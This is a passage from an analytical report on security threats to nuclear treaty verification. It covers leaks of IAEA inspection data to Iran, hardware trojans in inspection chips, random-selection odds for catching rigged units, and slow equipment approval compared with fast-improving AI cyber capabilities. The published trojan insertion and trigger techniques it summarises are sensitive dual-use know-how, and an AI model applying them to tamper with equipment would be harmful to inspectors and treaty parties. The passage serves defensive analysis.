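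An earlier account of such a leak appeared in the Wall Street Journal. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) reported that Iranian officials had obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials wrote notes on the reports and discussed how to respond to the agency's investigations. They credited "intelligence methods" for obtaining the reports.

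The Times of Israel's *Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers* reports, from the same investigation, that one agency document set out what the agency knew about a heavy-water site near Arak and 18 questions it planned to ask. Someone sent the document to Iranian officials on 19 May 2004. Iran's intelligence service warned officials three days ahead to prepare for an inspection of that site. Iran was then provisionally applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, usually at 24 hours' notice. If the agency had not yet announced the visit, the warning gave Iran two extra days to get ready.

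These papers came from an archive that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. An intelligence service from a country opposed to Iran's nuclear programme showed them to the Wall Street Journal. Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, then published eight files, according to SpaceWar's *Israel accuses Iran of stealing documents from UN nuclear watchdog* (2022). Israel had an interest in which papers became public, but a former IAEA official told the newspaper that the agency documents were authentic, which makes forgery unlikely.

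The 2022 and 2025 accounts may describe the same leak. Both involve questions that inspectors had not yet asked. "A few years ago" would be an odd way to describe 2004, but it would fit the time when agency staff found their own papers in the Iranian archive, which the agency received in 2018 or 2019. However, Albright and colleagues listed the 2025 finding as new information. It is therefore unclear whether Iran obtained agency documents once or several times, and whether it still can.

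### How information gets out

Outsiders have broken into the IAEA's computers at least once. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo posted contact details for more than 100 experts who had worked with the agency. The IAEA confirmed that someone had stolen information from an old server, which it had shut down some time earlier. Yukiya Amano, the agency's head at the time, said he did not believe the thieves had taken sensitive safeguards information. The group had a Persian name and wanted the experts to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities, but this does not prove that Iran was behind the theft.

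Confidential information can also leak through inspectors' own equipment. In May 2011 news agencies reported that the IAEA was investigating whether Iranian officials had got into phones and laptops that inspectors had left unattended during visits. The reports relied on unnamed diplomats, and no known public finding has confirmed them. The suspicion was still reasonable, because a host left alone with a laptop for an hour can copy its data or alter it, just as it could alter a detector in its own storeroom.

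An insider could have copied the documents that Iran obtained, though there is no public confirmation that one did. A list of questions that inspectors have not yet asked would normally stay within the safeguards department, so an insider or an intrusion seems a more likely source than a government with a seat on the Board.

The agency's reports to the Board routinely leak, and governments are the most likely source. The Associated Press saw the June 2026 report on Iran on the day it was dated, according to WTOP News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). The AP also obtained the report sent to member states on 13 November, as Boston 25 News' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* shows. The IAEA marked the June report "For official use only", but anyone can read it on the website Iran Watch. The IAEA has itself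 posted at least one report with the same marking, from September 2025, on its website.

These leaks do less damage than the loss of an inspection plan, because the agency writes the reports for dozens of governments and presumably expects them to be shared further. Some leaks have informed the public. In April 2004, journalists obtained an internal report on visits to Iranian centrifuge workshops. Iran had claimed that inspectors had unrestricted access, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Restricted Inspectors, IAEA Says*, the report described a "managed" visit at which inspectors could not use their own cameras.

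But a leak can also spread a suspicion the agency has not confirmed. In 2009 the press obtained excerpts of an agency paper suggesting that Iran might have received more weapons information from the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan's network than it had admitted. Common Dreams (2009) pointed out that the document behind this suspicion only outlined procedures for casting uranium, and that the agency had found no evidence that Iran ever acquired the technology.

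Leaks do not always work against the inspected state. This month Al Mayadeen, a Beirut broadcaster, published letters between Iran and Grossi within hours of the agency sending them to member states, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak. In the letters, Iran warned that unauthorised disclosure of information about its nuclear sites, material and staff could irreparably harm its security.

### Iran's case against the agency

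In June 2025 Iranian media began publishing documents that they said Iranian intelligence had taken from Israel. Euronews' Arabic service reported that Iran's Mehr News Agency claimed the documents showed Grossi had worked with Israel since 2016, partly through Israel's ambassador to the IAEA, Merav Zafary-Odiz.

The first batch contained little to support this, according to JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, which first appeared in an Israeli newspaper. One document was an Israeli request to meet Grossi when he chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports. Another was an email exchange between Zafary-Odiz and someone at the University of Washington about speaking on a panel. The Iranian outlet claimed that her correspondent, "Ali", represented the IAEA, but did not substantiate this.

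The newspaper was not neutral, but neither document as described shows anyone handing over safeguards information. Grossi did not become head of the agency until December 2019, and a request for a meeting is ordinary diplomacy. He said the stolen Israeli material probably concerned Soreq, an Israeli nuclear research centre that the IAEA inspects. If so, some contact between Israel and the agency was to be expected. Israel would also have lost the papers from its own files, which no precaution by the IAEA could have prevented.

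Iran has since made the charge more directly. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said this month that Grossi had become part of the enemy and was passing information to it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İran*. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) also reported the accusation. Eslami was commenting on President Trump's threat to attack Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near the Natanz enrichment plant. But in September Grossi said that inspectors still had not been able to enter the complex and that satellite images showed new activity there, as Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026) reported. The agency therefore had little inside knowledge of the site to pass on.

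Iran's mission in Vienna accused Grossi of breaching the safeguards agreement and the IAEA's statute by discussing the locations of nuclear material and facilities in interviews, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams Grossi's remarks as violation of safeguards deal*. The duty of confidentiality covers statements in interviews as well as stolen files. Grossi would have broken it if he revealed something that the agency knew only through safeguards. Mehr does not quote the remarks, so its report does not show whether he did.

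### What a leak can do

A state that knows the inspectors' questions in advance has more time to prepare its answers, though it will often see the questions eventually. The IAEA (2025) says that in 2019 it formally asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and gave Iran detailed information on which it had based its requests. Iran disputes receiving such detail. A stolen assessment is more useful than a formal request because it also shows what the agency has not found out. David Albright told the Wall Street Journal that Iran could admit to what the agency already knew and better hide the rest.

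The Gchine uranium mine illustrates the danger. *Gchine Coverup Part 3* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) reports that Iran built the mine for its nuclear weapons programme and later presented it as civilian. In about September 2004, a Revolutionary Guards general warned the head of the weapons programme to expect IAEA questions about the mine and ordered him to prepare a scheme. Officials then falsified the records of Kimia Maadan, a company that had worked on the mine. The company had closed in December 2001, but the new record dated its closure to June 2003, which supported the claim that Iran's civilian atomic agency had been in charge throughout.

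In 2008 the IAEA accepted Iran's account as consistent with its own information, but it partly reversed that conclusion in 2015. Foreknowledge may have helped the deception, but it was not the only cause. Iran began transferring the mine to civilian control in March 2003, more than a year before the document with the 18 questions reached its officials. Albright and Burkhard's timeline also does not trace the general's warning to a particular stolen document.

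Leaked information could also help a third party choose what to bomb, as Iran fears. No public evidence shows that Israel or the United States used leaked safeguards information to choose targets in 2025 or 2026. The agency could not have revealed the exact location of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, because it still does not know it. But it knew the older plants in detail, so Iran's concern about them is reasonable even without proof of a leak.

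Fear of leaks could make states less willing to declare what they have. Iran has restricted inspectors' access since the attacks on its nuclear sites, first by requiring its top security council to approve inspections, as SpaceWar reported in September 2025. In August 2026, Iran said that inspectors could not visit damaged sites without a new protocol for wartime conditions, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). The attacks probably explain most of these restrictions. There is little direct evidence that other countries have declared less because the agency's information leaks, but such evidence would be hard to find, since a state that withholds a site for this reason would not announce it.

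States can also control who sees their secrets by rejecting individual inspectors. Iran withdrew its approval of some inspectors after Britain, France and Germany backed a Board resolution against it. In its assessment of 31 May 2025, the agency complained that Iran had made safeguards less effective by removing experienced inspectors. Iran replied that it could not be expected to have full confidence in inspectors from those countries, and that the agency's Iran office still had 125 inspectors at the end of 2024. Replacing an inspector may not make a leak less likely, and the new inspector will need time to learn what the old one knew about the plants.

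## Hidden changes in chips and the supply chain

A state can refuse an inspector it distrusts, but neither the state nor the IAEA can vet everyone who worked on the chips inside a camera or detector. A hidden change to one of those chips, known as a hardware trojan, could help the inspector by leaking the host's secrets, or help the host by making a fake item look genuine when secretly triggered. Researchers have shown that these changes can be extremely small, and the best way to look for them destroys the chip. An inspector therefore has to judge the chip in use by examining others that are supposed to be identical.

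### How a chip gets made and delivered

Engineers first use a specialised programming language to describe what the chip should do. Software turns the description into a network of logic gates, the small circuits that perform single operations such as AND or NOT. More software arranges the gates and draws the wires between them. The design company sends the layout file to a foundry, which makes masks from it and uses them to print the circuit onto silicon. After packaging and testing, someone loads any secret keys, and the chip goes onto a circuit board and into a device.

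Most chip design companies have no foundry of their own. They also buy design software and ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms, so even a simple chip involves many companies.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, identifies three stages at which someone could insert a trojan: design, manufacturing, and the integration of bought-in blocks with the new circuit. It rates the threat at 10 if people at all three stages conspire, at 8 without the manufacturer and at 6 without the designer. The scale is relative and reflects the researchers' judgement, but the reasoning is sound. A designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that testing will almost never produce, while a manufacturer has to add something to a finished layout. The paper also considers testing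 critical, because a corrupt tester could let altered chips through.

In one analysis, nobody can insert a trojan once the chip has been delivered. That is true of the chip itself, but a state with access to a foundry could make an altered copy and swap it for the original while the equipment was in storage. In *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, a Sandia paper, Haddal, DeLand and colleagues point out that owners usually regard equipment as fairly safe once it is in use, because they control access to it. IAEA equipment, however, is used in the operator's plant. Someone could also alter it at the supplier's site if it goes back for repair.

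### Two published demonstrations

Chipmakers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each transistor conducts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated a method, first presented in 2013, of sabotaging a chip by changing the dopants in transistors already in its design. Because this change adds no gates or wires, the chip looks correct on every wiring layer, even under fine optical inspection or when compared with a chip known to be good.

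They tried the method on an encryption circuit and on part of a random number generator derived from one in Intel processors. A sabotaged random number generator would be a serious problem for a camera that signs its pictures, because anyone who can guess the camera's key can forge its signature.

However, the method can only alter existing circuits, so it is hard to build a trojan that waits for an elaborate signal. Ordinary testing is more likely to expose a trojan that does not wait. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) showed how to combine a small trojan with a well-hidden trigger.

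Researchers added a hardware trojan, a tiny analogue circuit, to the empty space in a finished processor layout. The circuit contains a capacitor that gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches. In normal use the charge leaks away. If the wire switches rapidly enough for long enough, the capacitor fills up and the circuit changes the bit that records whether a program has supervisor privileges. A digital counter for the same job would need hundreds of gates, but this trojan can be as small as one gate. The researchers had the processor manufactured and showed that a specially written program triggered the trojan, while a varied set of ordinary test programs did not.

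These demonstrations are at least ten years old, and they prove only that such changes are possible. An information barrier would also be harder to attack than a general-purpose processor, because it runs one agreed program and the attacker could not simply load another. The trigger would have to come from something the attacker still controlled, such as the object being measured.

### What examination can find

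To check a finished chip thoroughly, analysts grind or etch it away, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout file. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works on four chips whose images and layouts other researchers had published in 2023. The chips spanned successive manufacturing generations, from 90 nanometres down to 28.

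Designers assemble such chips from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple function. Dorschel and colleagues considered an attacker who replaces one cell with another of the same width. In the images, the vertical connections inside a cell appear as bright dots. They worked out the typical pattern of dots for each type of cell from 50 examples. A cell is suspicious if its dots fit another type better than the type named in the design.

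On the earlier researchers' detection test, the method was the first to find every altered cell. However, it raised many more false alarms than previous methods on the 65-nanometre chip, where bright flaws in the images looked like connections.

But some cells with different functions have identical patterns of dots. The 28-nanometre cell library contained five such pairs, and the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries one each. Most of the pairs are opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it. In a 28-nanometre processor layout, Dorschel and colleagues had to swap only two cells to give every program full privileges. They did not manufacture the processor, and a program that tried to use privileges it should not have would reveal the change. Hiding the trojan behind a trigger would take many more swaps.

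Sharper images of the same kind would not distinguish these pairs. Microscope methods that show dopants could distinguish some of them, and can also reveal changes like those Becker and colleagues made, but imaging a whole chip this way would be difficult and expensive. The study also leaves out the case of a foundry that changes the manufacturing process itself, and its authors doubt that any practical defence exists against an attacker with no restrictions.

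AI is most useful for handling the large volume of images. Imaging one chip often produces hundreds of gigabytes of them, and somebody has to trace the wires they show. *SAMSEM* (2026) adapts a general image-segmentation model to this task, using images of 14 different chips. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes other neural networks that turn microscope images into layout files or search layout images for trojans. However, reconstructing a complete circuit requires tracing with very few errors, and AI cannot find a difference that the images do not show. Dorschel and colleagues obtained their results without AI, using conventional software.

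AI can also examine a chip's design before manufacture. *TROJAN-GUARD* (2025) treats a circuit as a graph of connected parts and trains a neural network to recognise trojans in it. The researchers inserted the trojans used for training themselves, so the network may do worse against one that a state laboratory designed to differ from those in the published literature.

Ideally, an inspector would scan the unit in use without damaging it. According to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), the chip industry has no great options for doing this quickly and in-house at resolutions finer than 500 nanometres. A resolution of 500 nanometres is far too coarse to check a 28-nanometre chip. Synchrotrons, very large particle accelerators, produce much better X-ray images, but few hosts would let a machine that had measured a warhead be taken to one.

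### Making a trojan harder to insert

The parties can make an attack harder by designing the device together, so that no single designer can quietly add a feature. Rekhi and colleagues consider a malicious designer the most dangerous conspirator. MacArthur and colleagues would also give each side an identical "gold copy" of the finished system. Joint design does not cover the design software or any circuit blocks bought from suppliers, so the parties would have to check those separately.

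They could also agree to leave out cells that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine types in the five identical 28-nanometre pairs, the design grew by only 0.013%, with similarly small penalties in speed and power. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belonged in the design. This precaution seems well worth taking, particularly because the parties need to do the analysis only once for each library.

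Another approach is to buy ordinary parts from open stock. A supplier that does not know who will buy a chip would have to alter a large part of its production to reach one treaty device. Orders for safeguards equipment, by contrast, tend to reveal the user because the market is small, as Haddal and colleagues note. The 6502 warhead detector takes this approach further by using decades-old chips.

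The disadvantage of ordinary parts is that they come with functions the device does not need, such as wireless connections. Even after software turns these off, it can turn them back on, possibly without the user knowing. A commercial chip with an unpublished design would also break MacArthur and colleagues' rule against black boxes.

The IAEA can reduce the risk by choosing manufacturers and carriers it trusts, auditing their facilities and collecting equipment directly from the factory. Haddal and colleagues also recommend checking software against a digital fingerprint sent by a separate route, so that someone who replaced a download would not automatically control the fingerprint too. These measures make sense for an inspecting agency, but between two rival states, the factory that one side trusts may be the one the other suspects most. Building a neutral factory would be expensive. Yang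 and colleagues cited a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020. The parties could instead use an older, cheaper process, which would also make the chips easier to inspect.

Some commercial defences do not suit a treaty. In logic locking, for example, the designer adds gates that work properly only with a secret key, which makes the design harder for the foundry to steal. In a verification device, whoever held the key would know something about the machine that the other party did not.

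### Ten units and four examinations

None of these precautions proves that the finished unit is free of hidden changes, so the parties would still need to select units at random from identical copies. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues stress in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, an earlier Los Alamos paper, that random selection does not authenticate anything by itself. It lets the inspector examine a unit later, at home and without the host watching, but the examination must still be able to detect tampering.

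Suppose there are ten units. The inspector picks one to use and four to take apart, and the other five become spares. The host secretly rigs two. There is a 2 in 10 chance that the inspector picks a rigged unit for use. One rigged unit then remains among the other nine, and the chance that it escapes the four examinations is 5 in 9. If the laboratory never misses a rigged unit, the host's chance of success is

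2/10 × 5/9 = 1/9, or about 11%

As in the earlier example with three examinations, two is the best number for the host to rig.

Now suppose the laboratory notices a rigged unit only half the time. The second rigged unit escapes if the inspector does not take it, or takes it and misses the alteration, which gives 5/9 + (4/9 × 1/2) = 7/9. Rigging two then succeeds about 16% of the time, and the host does better by rigging more:

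| Units rigged | Success if the laboratory never misses | Caught | Success if it misses half | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 40% | 10.0% | 20% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 67% | 15.6% | 37% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 83% | 17.9% | 50% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 93% | 18.1% | 62% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 98% | 16.9% | 71% |

In the remaining cases, the rigged units do no harm and nobody finds them. With the weaker laboratory, the host's best plan is to rig four units, which succeeds about 18% of the time. A cautious host might still rig only one or two. Against the perfect laboratory, rigging two units instead of one raises the host's chance of success by about one percentage point and its chance of exposure by 27 points.

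These figures hold only if each examination is an independent chance to notice the alteration, which is often unrealistic. If all the rigged units have the same trojan and the laboratory uses the same method on each, it will probably find the trojan in every rigged unit it examines or in none. Suppose there is an even chance that the laboratory can detect that kind of trojan at all. The host then does best to rig all ten units, and it will succeed half the time whether the laboratory takes apart one unit or four.

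Random selection works best against someone who has to open a few units by hand. Its biggest weakness against trojans is that a foundry can alter a mask and put the same trojan into every chip made from it. Choosing at random among those chips achieves nothing unless the examination can find the trojan. The earlier Los Alamos paper suggested that complexity matters less if a part is small enough to take home and examine. That seems too optimistic for modern chips, given the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found. Buying the chips from several production runs would help, since an attacker might not have reached them all.

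Examining whole machines is also expensive. MacArthur and colleagues therefore recommended building them from modules, and described a neutron detector made of six separate slabs, so the inspector could take home a few of them instead of the entire detector. But the modules should not be too small, because small parts are harder to keep track of.

### What repeated inspections change

If the parties draw from a new batch of ten for every inspection, a host that needs to cheat each time is very unlikely to succeed. Against the perfect laboratory, a host that rigs two units in each of five batches has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of succeeding in all five inspections. Even with the laboratory that misses half, a host that rigs four units in each batch has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance.

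A host that needs only one false result, and keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, has much better odds. If it rigs two units per batch against the perfect laboratory, it has about a 14% chance of succeeding before it is caught. If it rigs only one, the chance rises to 20%, because most failed attempts go unnoticed. Against the laboratory that misses half, the chance is 33%. Repetition therefore protects well against continuous cheating but less well against a patient host that needs to cheat successfully only once.

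Repetition gives no such protection if the laboratory cannot find the trojan, because the same method will miss it in every batch. In the earlier example, the host's overall chance stays at one half. The inspector would do better to change the method from time to time or give some units to a different laboratory. Keeping some dismantled parts would also help, because a later method might find what an earlier one missed.

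The parties also have to draw a unit at random again for each inspection. If they draw once and use the same unit for ten years, a host that was lucky in that draw can cheat for all ten.

### Keeping the chosen unit and its spares unchanged

Joint seals can help show whether anyone has opened or replaced the chosen unit or a spare since the draw, though they have the weaknesses that Johnston's team found. Spares also give the host another chance to get a rigged unit into use. If the host has rigged one unit in ten and the first unit breaks down, the chance that a rigged unit is in use at some point rises from 10% to 20%. The host might even cause the breakdown. The inspector could respond by drawing the replacement at random and sending more of the spares to the laboratory at the same time.

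Another way to detect a swap is a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that identifies a chip by tiny, accidental manufacturing differences. Many memory chips, for example, start up with an unpredictable pattern of ones and zeros that is almost the same each time for one chip but differs between chips. A device can turn the pattern into a cryptographic key whenever it needs one, so it does not have to store the key. Alternatively, the inspector can record how the PUF responds to a set of challenges, then repeat some of them later to check that the chip is still the same one.

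Forden (2019), in *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command*, another Sandia report, proposed putting PUFs inside warheads. Inspectors would record the responses when the warhead was assembled, and the owner would not have the list. They could then check many more warheads on a visit, including some mounted on missiles, without moving them to a detector. Forden calculated the chance that inspectors who check N of M warheads miss all K that someone has diverted:

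P = (M − K)/M × (M − K − 1)/(M − 1) × … × (M − K − N + 1)/(M − N + 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next warhead checked is still in place. With an arsenal of 1,550 and 50 successful checks, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than about 89 warheads are missing. With 200 successful checks, that number falls to about 22. If only one warhead were missing, 50 checks would fail to detect the loss about 97% of the time, so Forden's report overstates the result when it describes the 95% figure as leaving only a 5% chance of diverting any warhead undetected.

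Someone with unlimited access to a PUF could record enough of its responses to build an imitation, so Forden proposed making the PUF destroy itself after a fixed number of challenges. He also thought more research was needed on whether PUFs stay stable over a weapon's lifetime. Many hosts would probably object to any treaty electronics inside a warhead.

Using PUFs in the inspection equipment seems more practical. The parties could record every chip's responses before the draw and check them again before each measurement. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* cites proposals to record a chip's identity in a shared ledger at each step of the supply chain. But a PUF only shows that a chip is the same one as before, so a chip that left the foundry with a trojan would pass every check.

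### Whether it has ever happened

Nobody seems to have publicly documented a trojan in a chip used to verify a treaty. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice in any kind of equipment. The closest known parallel is the antennas reportedly placed in the UN's relay stations in Iraq, but those were extra equipment, not altered chips.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because a successful trojan would be hard to find and a government that found one might keep quiet. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead, and a machine that did this would be among the most tempting targets. But altering a chip at the foundry is harder than replacing an entire circuit board during the months the device will spend in the host's building.

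## Slow equipment approval against attacks sped up by AI

An attacker does not need to plant a trojan in a device that already contains an accidental flaw. Verification equipment often stays in service for ten years or more, and its reviewers can test it only against the attacks they know about. The ability of AI models to find and exploit software flaws is improving much faster than inspectors have ever replaced their equipment.

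### How long it has taken

The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk came into use about 22 months after the INF Treaty entered into force. AVNG, the Russian-built plutonium detector, took about eight years to go from a provisional specification to a demonstration, and nobody approved it for inspections.

The IAEA's cameras have taken longer than the scanner. Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016), in *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, date the current technology to around 2007 and its first use in the field to 2010. Hadfi (2014), in *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*, counted more than five years of development and expected the new cameras to replace over 1,200 older ones within another four or five years, or by about 2019. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that it had almost completed the changeover, but Finker and his colleagues had expected it to need the next generation of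 cameras from that year because the current ones would be going obsolete.

Seals change even more slowly. The metal cap seal dates from the 1960s, and the agency published its requirements for a new passive loop seal in 2020, according to *Puck Passive Loop Seal*. The new seal was still in development in 2021, when Enders and colleagues described it, and was still gradually replacing the old one in mid-2025.

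| Equipment | Starting point | Later milestone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CargoScan | Treaty in force, June 1988 | In use, March 1990 | 22 months |
| AVNG | Provisional specification, about 2001 | Demonstration, 2009 | About 8 years |
| IAEA cameras | Technology developed, about 2007 | Changeover almost complete, 2025 | About 18 years |
| IAEA passive seal | Requirements published, 2020 | Replacement under way, 2025 | 5 years so far |

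These intervals measure different things, and approval accounts for only part of each. CargoScan's 22 months include building the machine, AVNG's eight years include trouble with budgets, and most of the cameras' 18 years were spent installing them. But Haddal and colleagues wrote that authorisation alone can often take several years for a new piece of safeguards equipment. *Developing equipment for safeguards use by the IAEA*, an early survey of American technical support for the agency, had already found that many new devices needed "a surprisingly long time" to reach routine use.

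### From a requirement to an authorised device

The IAEA has no research and development resources, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so it depends mainly on support programmes run by its member states. The agency specifies its requirements, and a national laboratory or company working under one of these programmes designs a device and builds prototypes. Haddal and colleagues propose that the requirements also list what the device must not contain, such as an unnecessary Bluetooth link.

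The agency field-tests the prototypes at working nuclear plants to find out whether inspectors can use them and whether the devices get in the operator's way. Another team then looks for weaknesses. To keep it independent, this team must come from a different country's support programme than the one developing the device.

Authorisation follows this vulnerability review. The agency checks the device against the original requirements and confirms that its data security, usability and expected reliability have been assessed, that manuals exist, and that inspectors' training needs have been identified. General purchasing starts only after these checks. Each system also runs at headquarters before it goes to a site. For equipment that works unattended, this test typically lasts 90 days, the usual interval between inspectors' visits.

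Some of this time is well spent, because a device that fails after 60 days in a locked room leaves a gap in the record, and it is much better to find the fault during testing in Vienna. Security work also adds to the delay. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) found that involving vulnerability assessors while a seal was still being designed avoided many of the problems of a late review, but raised the cost and the time to deployment.

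Even after all this, a device may come into use one site at a time. The IAEA has deep-learning software that picks out relevant pictures from its cameras. By mid-2025 the agency had authorised it at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan.

A review can also go out of date even if the device hasn't changed. Haddal and colleagues warned that equipment designed today may lack the protection it will need in five to ten years. SHA-1, a common method of making the digital fingerprints used to check software, is an example. They advised against it because a recent attack had produced two different files with the same fingerprint, known as a collision. The attack, carried out in 2017 without the help of AI models, meant that any device that relied on SHA-1 and had passed its review a few years earlier was now less secure than its paperwork suggested.

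### When a device in the field needs a patch

If someone discovers a flaw in the software of a camera that the IAEA has installed in dozens of countries, the agency first has to work out which cameras run the affected version. Its asset register held about 55,600 active items in June 2025, including laboratory equipment and cameras, at its headquarters and in 59 states. At a 2014 workshop on maintaining safeguards software, held by the agency and the US government, participants complained that the agency had no inventory of its software and urged it to make one (Pepper, Pickett and colleagues, 2015, *The U.S./IAEA Workshop on Software Sustainability for Safeguards Instrumentation*). Finding the affected cameras has probably become easier since, because newer cameras can identify themselves and the agency now uses its remote links to check its inventory.

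Somebody then has to write the fix, which may be difficult. Companies and laboratories often own the methods built into safeguards software, which can keep the IAEA from getting the source code a programmer would need to edit. The support programme that paid for the software may consider its job finished on delivery. A small supplier may have had only one programmer who understood the code, and that person may have retired or died. According to Pepper and colleagues, the IAEA wanted to be able to make minor changes itself because asking a support programme for each one took too much time and money.

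A finished patch still needs approval. Haddal and colleagues recommend another vulnerability review after any modification, before the equipment goes back into use. If the agency also repeated the full 90-day test, even a patch written in an afternoon would be delayed by three months. Other inspectorates that share the camera and, in practice, the host would also have to accept the change.

The patch then has to reach the camera. An inspector can carry it there, which means waiting for a visit or arranging a special one. Sending it over a data link is faster, but an attacker could use the same link to change the camera's software. Haddal and colleagues point out that the owner may not notice when someone has tampered with an update.

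Meanwhile the agency has to decide whether to keep using a camera it knows is flawed. Switching it off will certainly leave a gap in the record, while leaving it on only risks a false record. The agency would usually do better to leave it on, visit more often and remeasure some of the material. A host whose warhead is being measured through a flawed information barrier would reasonably want the equipment switched off, because an inspector can repeat a measurement but the host cannot take back a leaked secret. The inspector and the host could therefore disagree about whether to keep a flawed machine in service.

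Patching a warhead detector would also be far more work. Nobody could rewrite AVNG's program chips, so correcting the program would require new chips. The host would have to certify them and the inspector would have to authenticate them. If the parties had picked the machine at random from identical copies, they would also have to make a new set of copies and pick again.

The software that inspectors use at their desks ages too. Moeslinger, Smejkal and colleagues report in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* that inspectorates had reviewed camera pictures with the previous program for more than two decades, and that it had become increasingly difficult to maintain. Review software is easier to replace than a camera in somebody else's plant, but a flaw in it could affect the pictures from many sites at once.

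### The doubling arithmetic

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, tracks how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months, and later every 4.7 months. The newest models have exceeded both trends, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

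If the length doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

Over a two-year approval, a doubling time of 8 months gives three doublings, or 8 times. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives just over five, or about 34 times. A model that could manage a one-hour task when the reviewers started would then manage a task of 8 hours, or of 34, by the time the device was ready to use. The same sum for other periods gives:

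| Period | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A 90-day test | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| CargoScan's 22 months | 6.7 times | 26 times |
| A two-year approval | 8 times | 34 times |
| AVNG's eight years | 4,096 times | 1.4 million times |

The last row is included as a warning against extrapolating too far. Nobody knows what a task 1.4 million times longer would be, and a trend measured over a year or two cannot support a forecast that far ahead. Even the two-year figures assume that the trend continues.

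The institute's estimates describe how models do on a particular set of test tasks, each with a known solution, so they also don't mean that a given device becomes 34 times easier to break. A real device may have no flaw that an attacker can reach, in which case a better model finds nothing, or it may have one that a competent person could find in an afternoon without a better model.

The danger from AI-assisted attacks is more likely to jump than to grow smoothly. Suppose reviewers spend two years approving a camera with a flaw that would take an expert 20 hours to find and exploit, and that today's models can handle one-hour tasks of this kind. The models need a little over four doublings to reach 20 hours. At 8 months per doubling, that takes almost three years, so the flaw would still be out of their reach when the approval ended. At 4.7 months per doubling, it takes about 20 months,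 so the flaw would be within reach before the first camera was installed.

Firmware, the software built into a device, may be harder to attack than an ordinary computer. The attacker has to obtain a copy, usually without the source code, and may have to imitate the device's hardware to run it. General figures for AI performance on cyber tasks do not show how well models handle those steps. No published test seems to have had an AI model attack a safeguards camera, an electronic seal or an information barrier, so the risk to these devices has to be inferred from other kinds of software. The inference is fairly strong for cameras, which contain a lot of ordinary software for networking, storage and encryption. The IAEA also prefers commercial products because they are cheaper, and an attacker can buy the same products and study them at leisure.

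### Isolated devices, small designs and defenders' models

Many of these devices have no connection to outside networks, so an AI model on a distant server cannot attack them. This isolation protects well against criminals and third countries, but much less against the host. A host could use AI models to look for a flaw in a copy of the device in its own laboratory, and then need only a few minutes with the real one. The attack might still fail at that stage. If the IAEA's camera destroys its keys when someone opens the housing, a flaw that can only be reached from inside is of little use, and language models offer little help with drilling through the aluminium undetected.

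The host can also attack a device without opening it, through the power supply, the data line or, with a warhead detector, the object being measured. If the detector's software mishandles an unusual pattern of gamma rays, the host could exploit the flaw by presenting a source that emits that pattern. Designers should therefore assume that the host can send the device any input, and that isolation protects mainly its internal parts.

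Simple equipment is a better answer where the job allows it. Inspectors can read the whole program of Kütt and Glaser's Apple IIe detector, and formal verification works best on small circuits. If the program has no flaws, it doesn't matter how quickly the attackers' models improve. There could still be a mistake in the specification or in a part that nobody checked as thoroughly. A small design should also need fewer patches, so slow approval does less harm. Simplicity doesn't help much with a camera that has to compress, sign, encrypt, store and transmit pictures for years.

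Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. They can also search for flaws before the device is deployed, when flaws are easy to fix, and work from design documents that attackers may not have. In principle, an inspector could run the best available model over every line of code before authorisation and remove every flaw it finds.

The IAEA cannot easily use AI to search for flaws in code it has never been given. The dispute over source code used to be mostly about the cost of repairs, but it now directly affects security, because a host with a copy of the firmware might be able to search it about as well as the agency could. Confidentiality is less of an obstacle. The agency is unlikely to want to send a camera's code to an outside company's servers, but it already runs an offline chatbot based on a language model. That chatbot is for administrative work, and searching code for flaws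 would take a much more capable model, but the agency could run one offline in a similar way.

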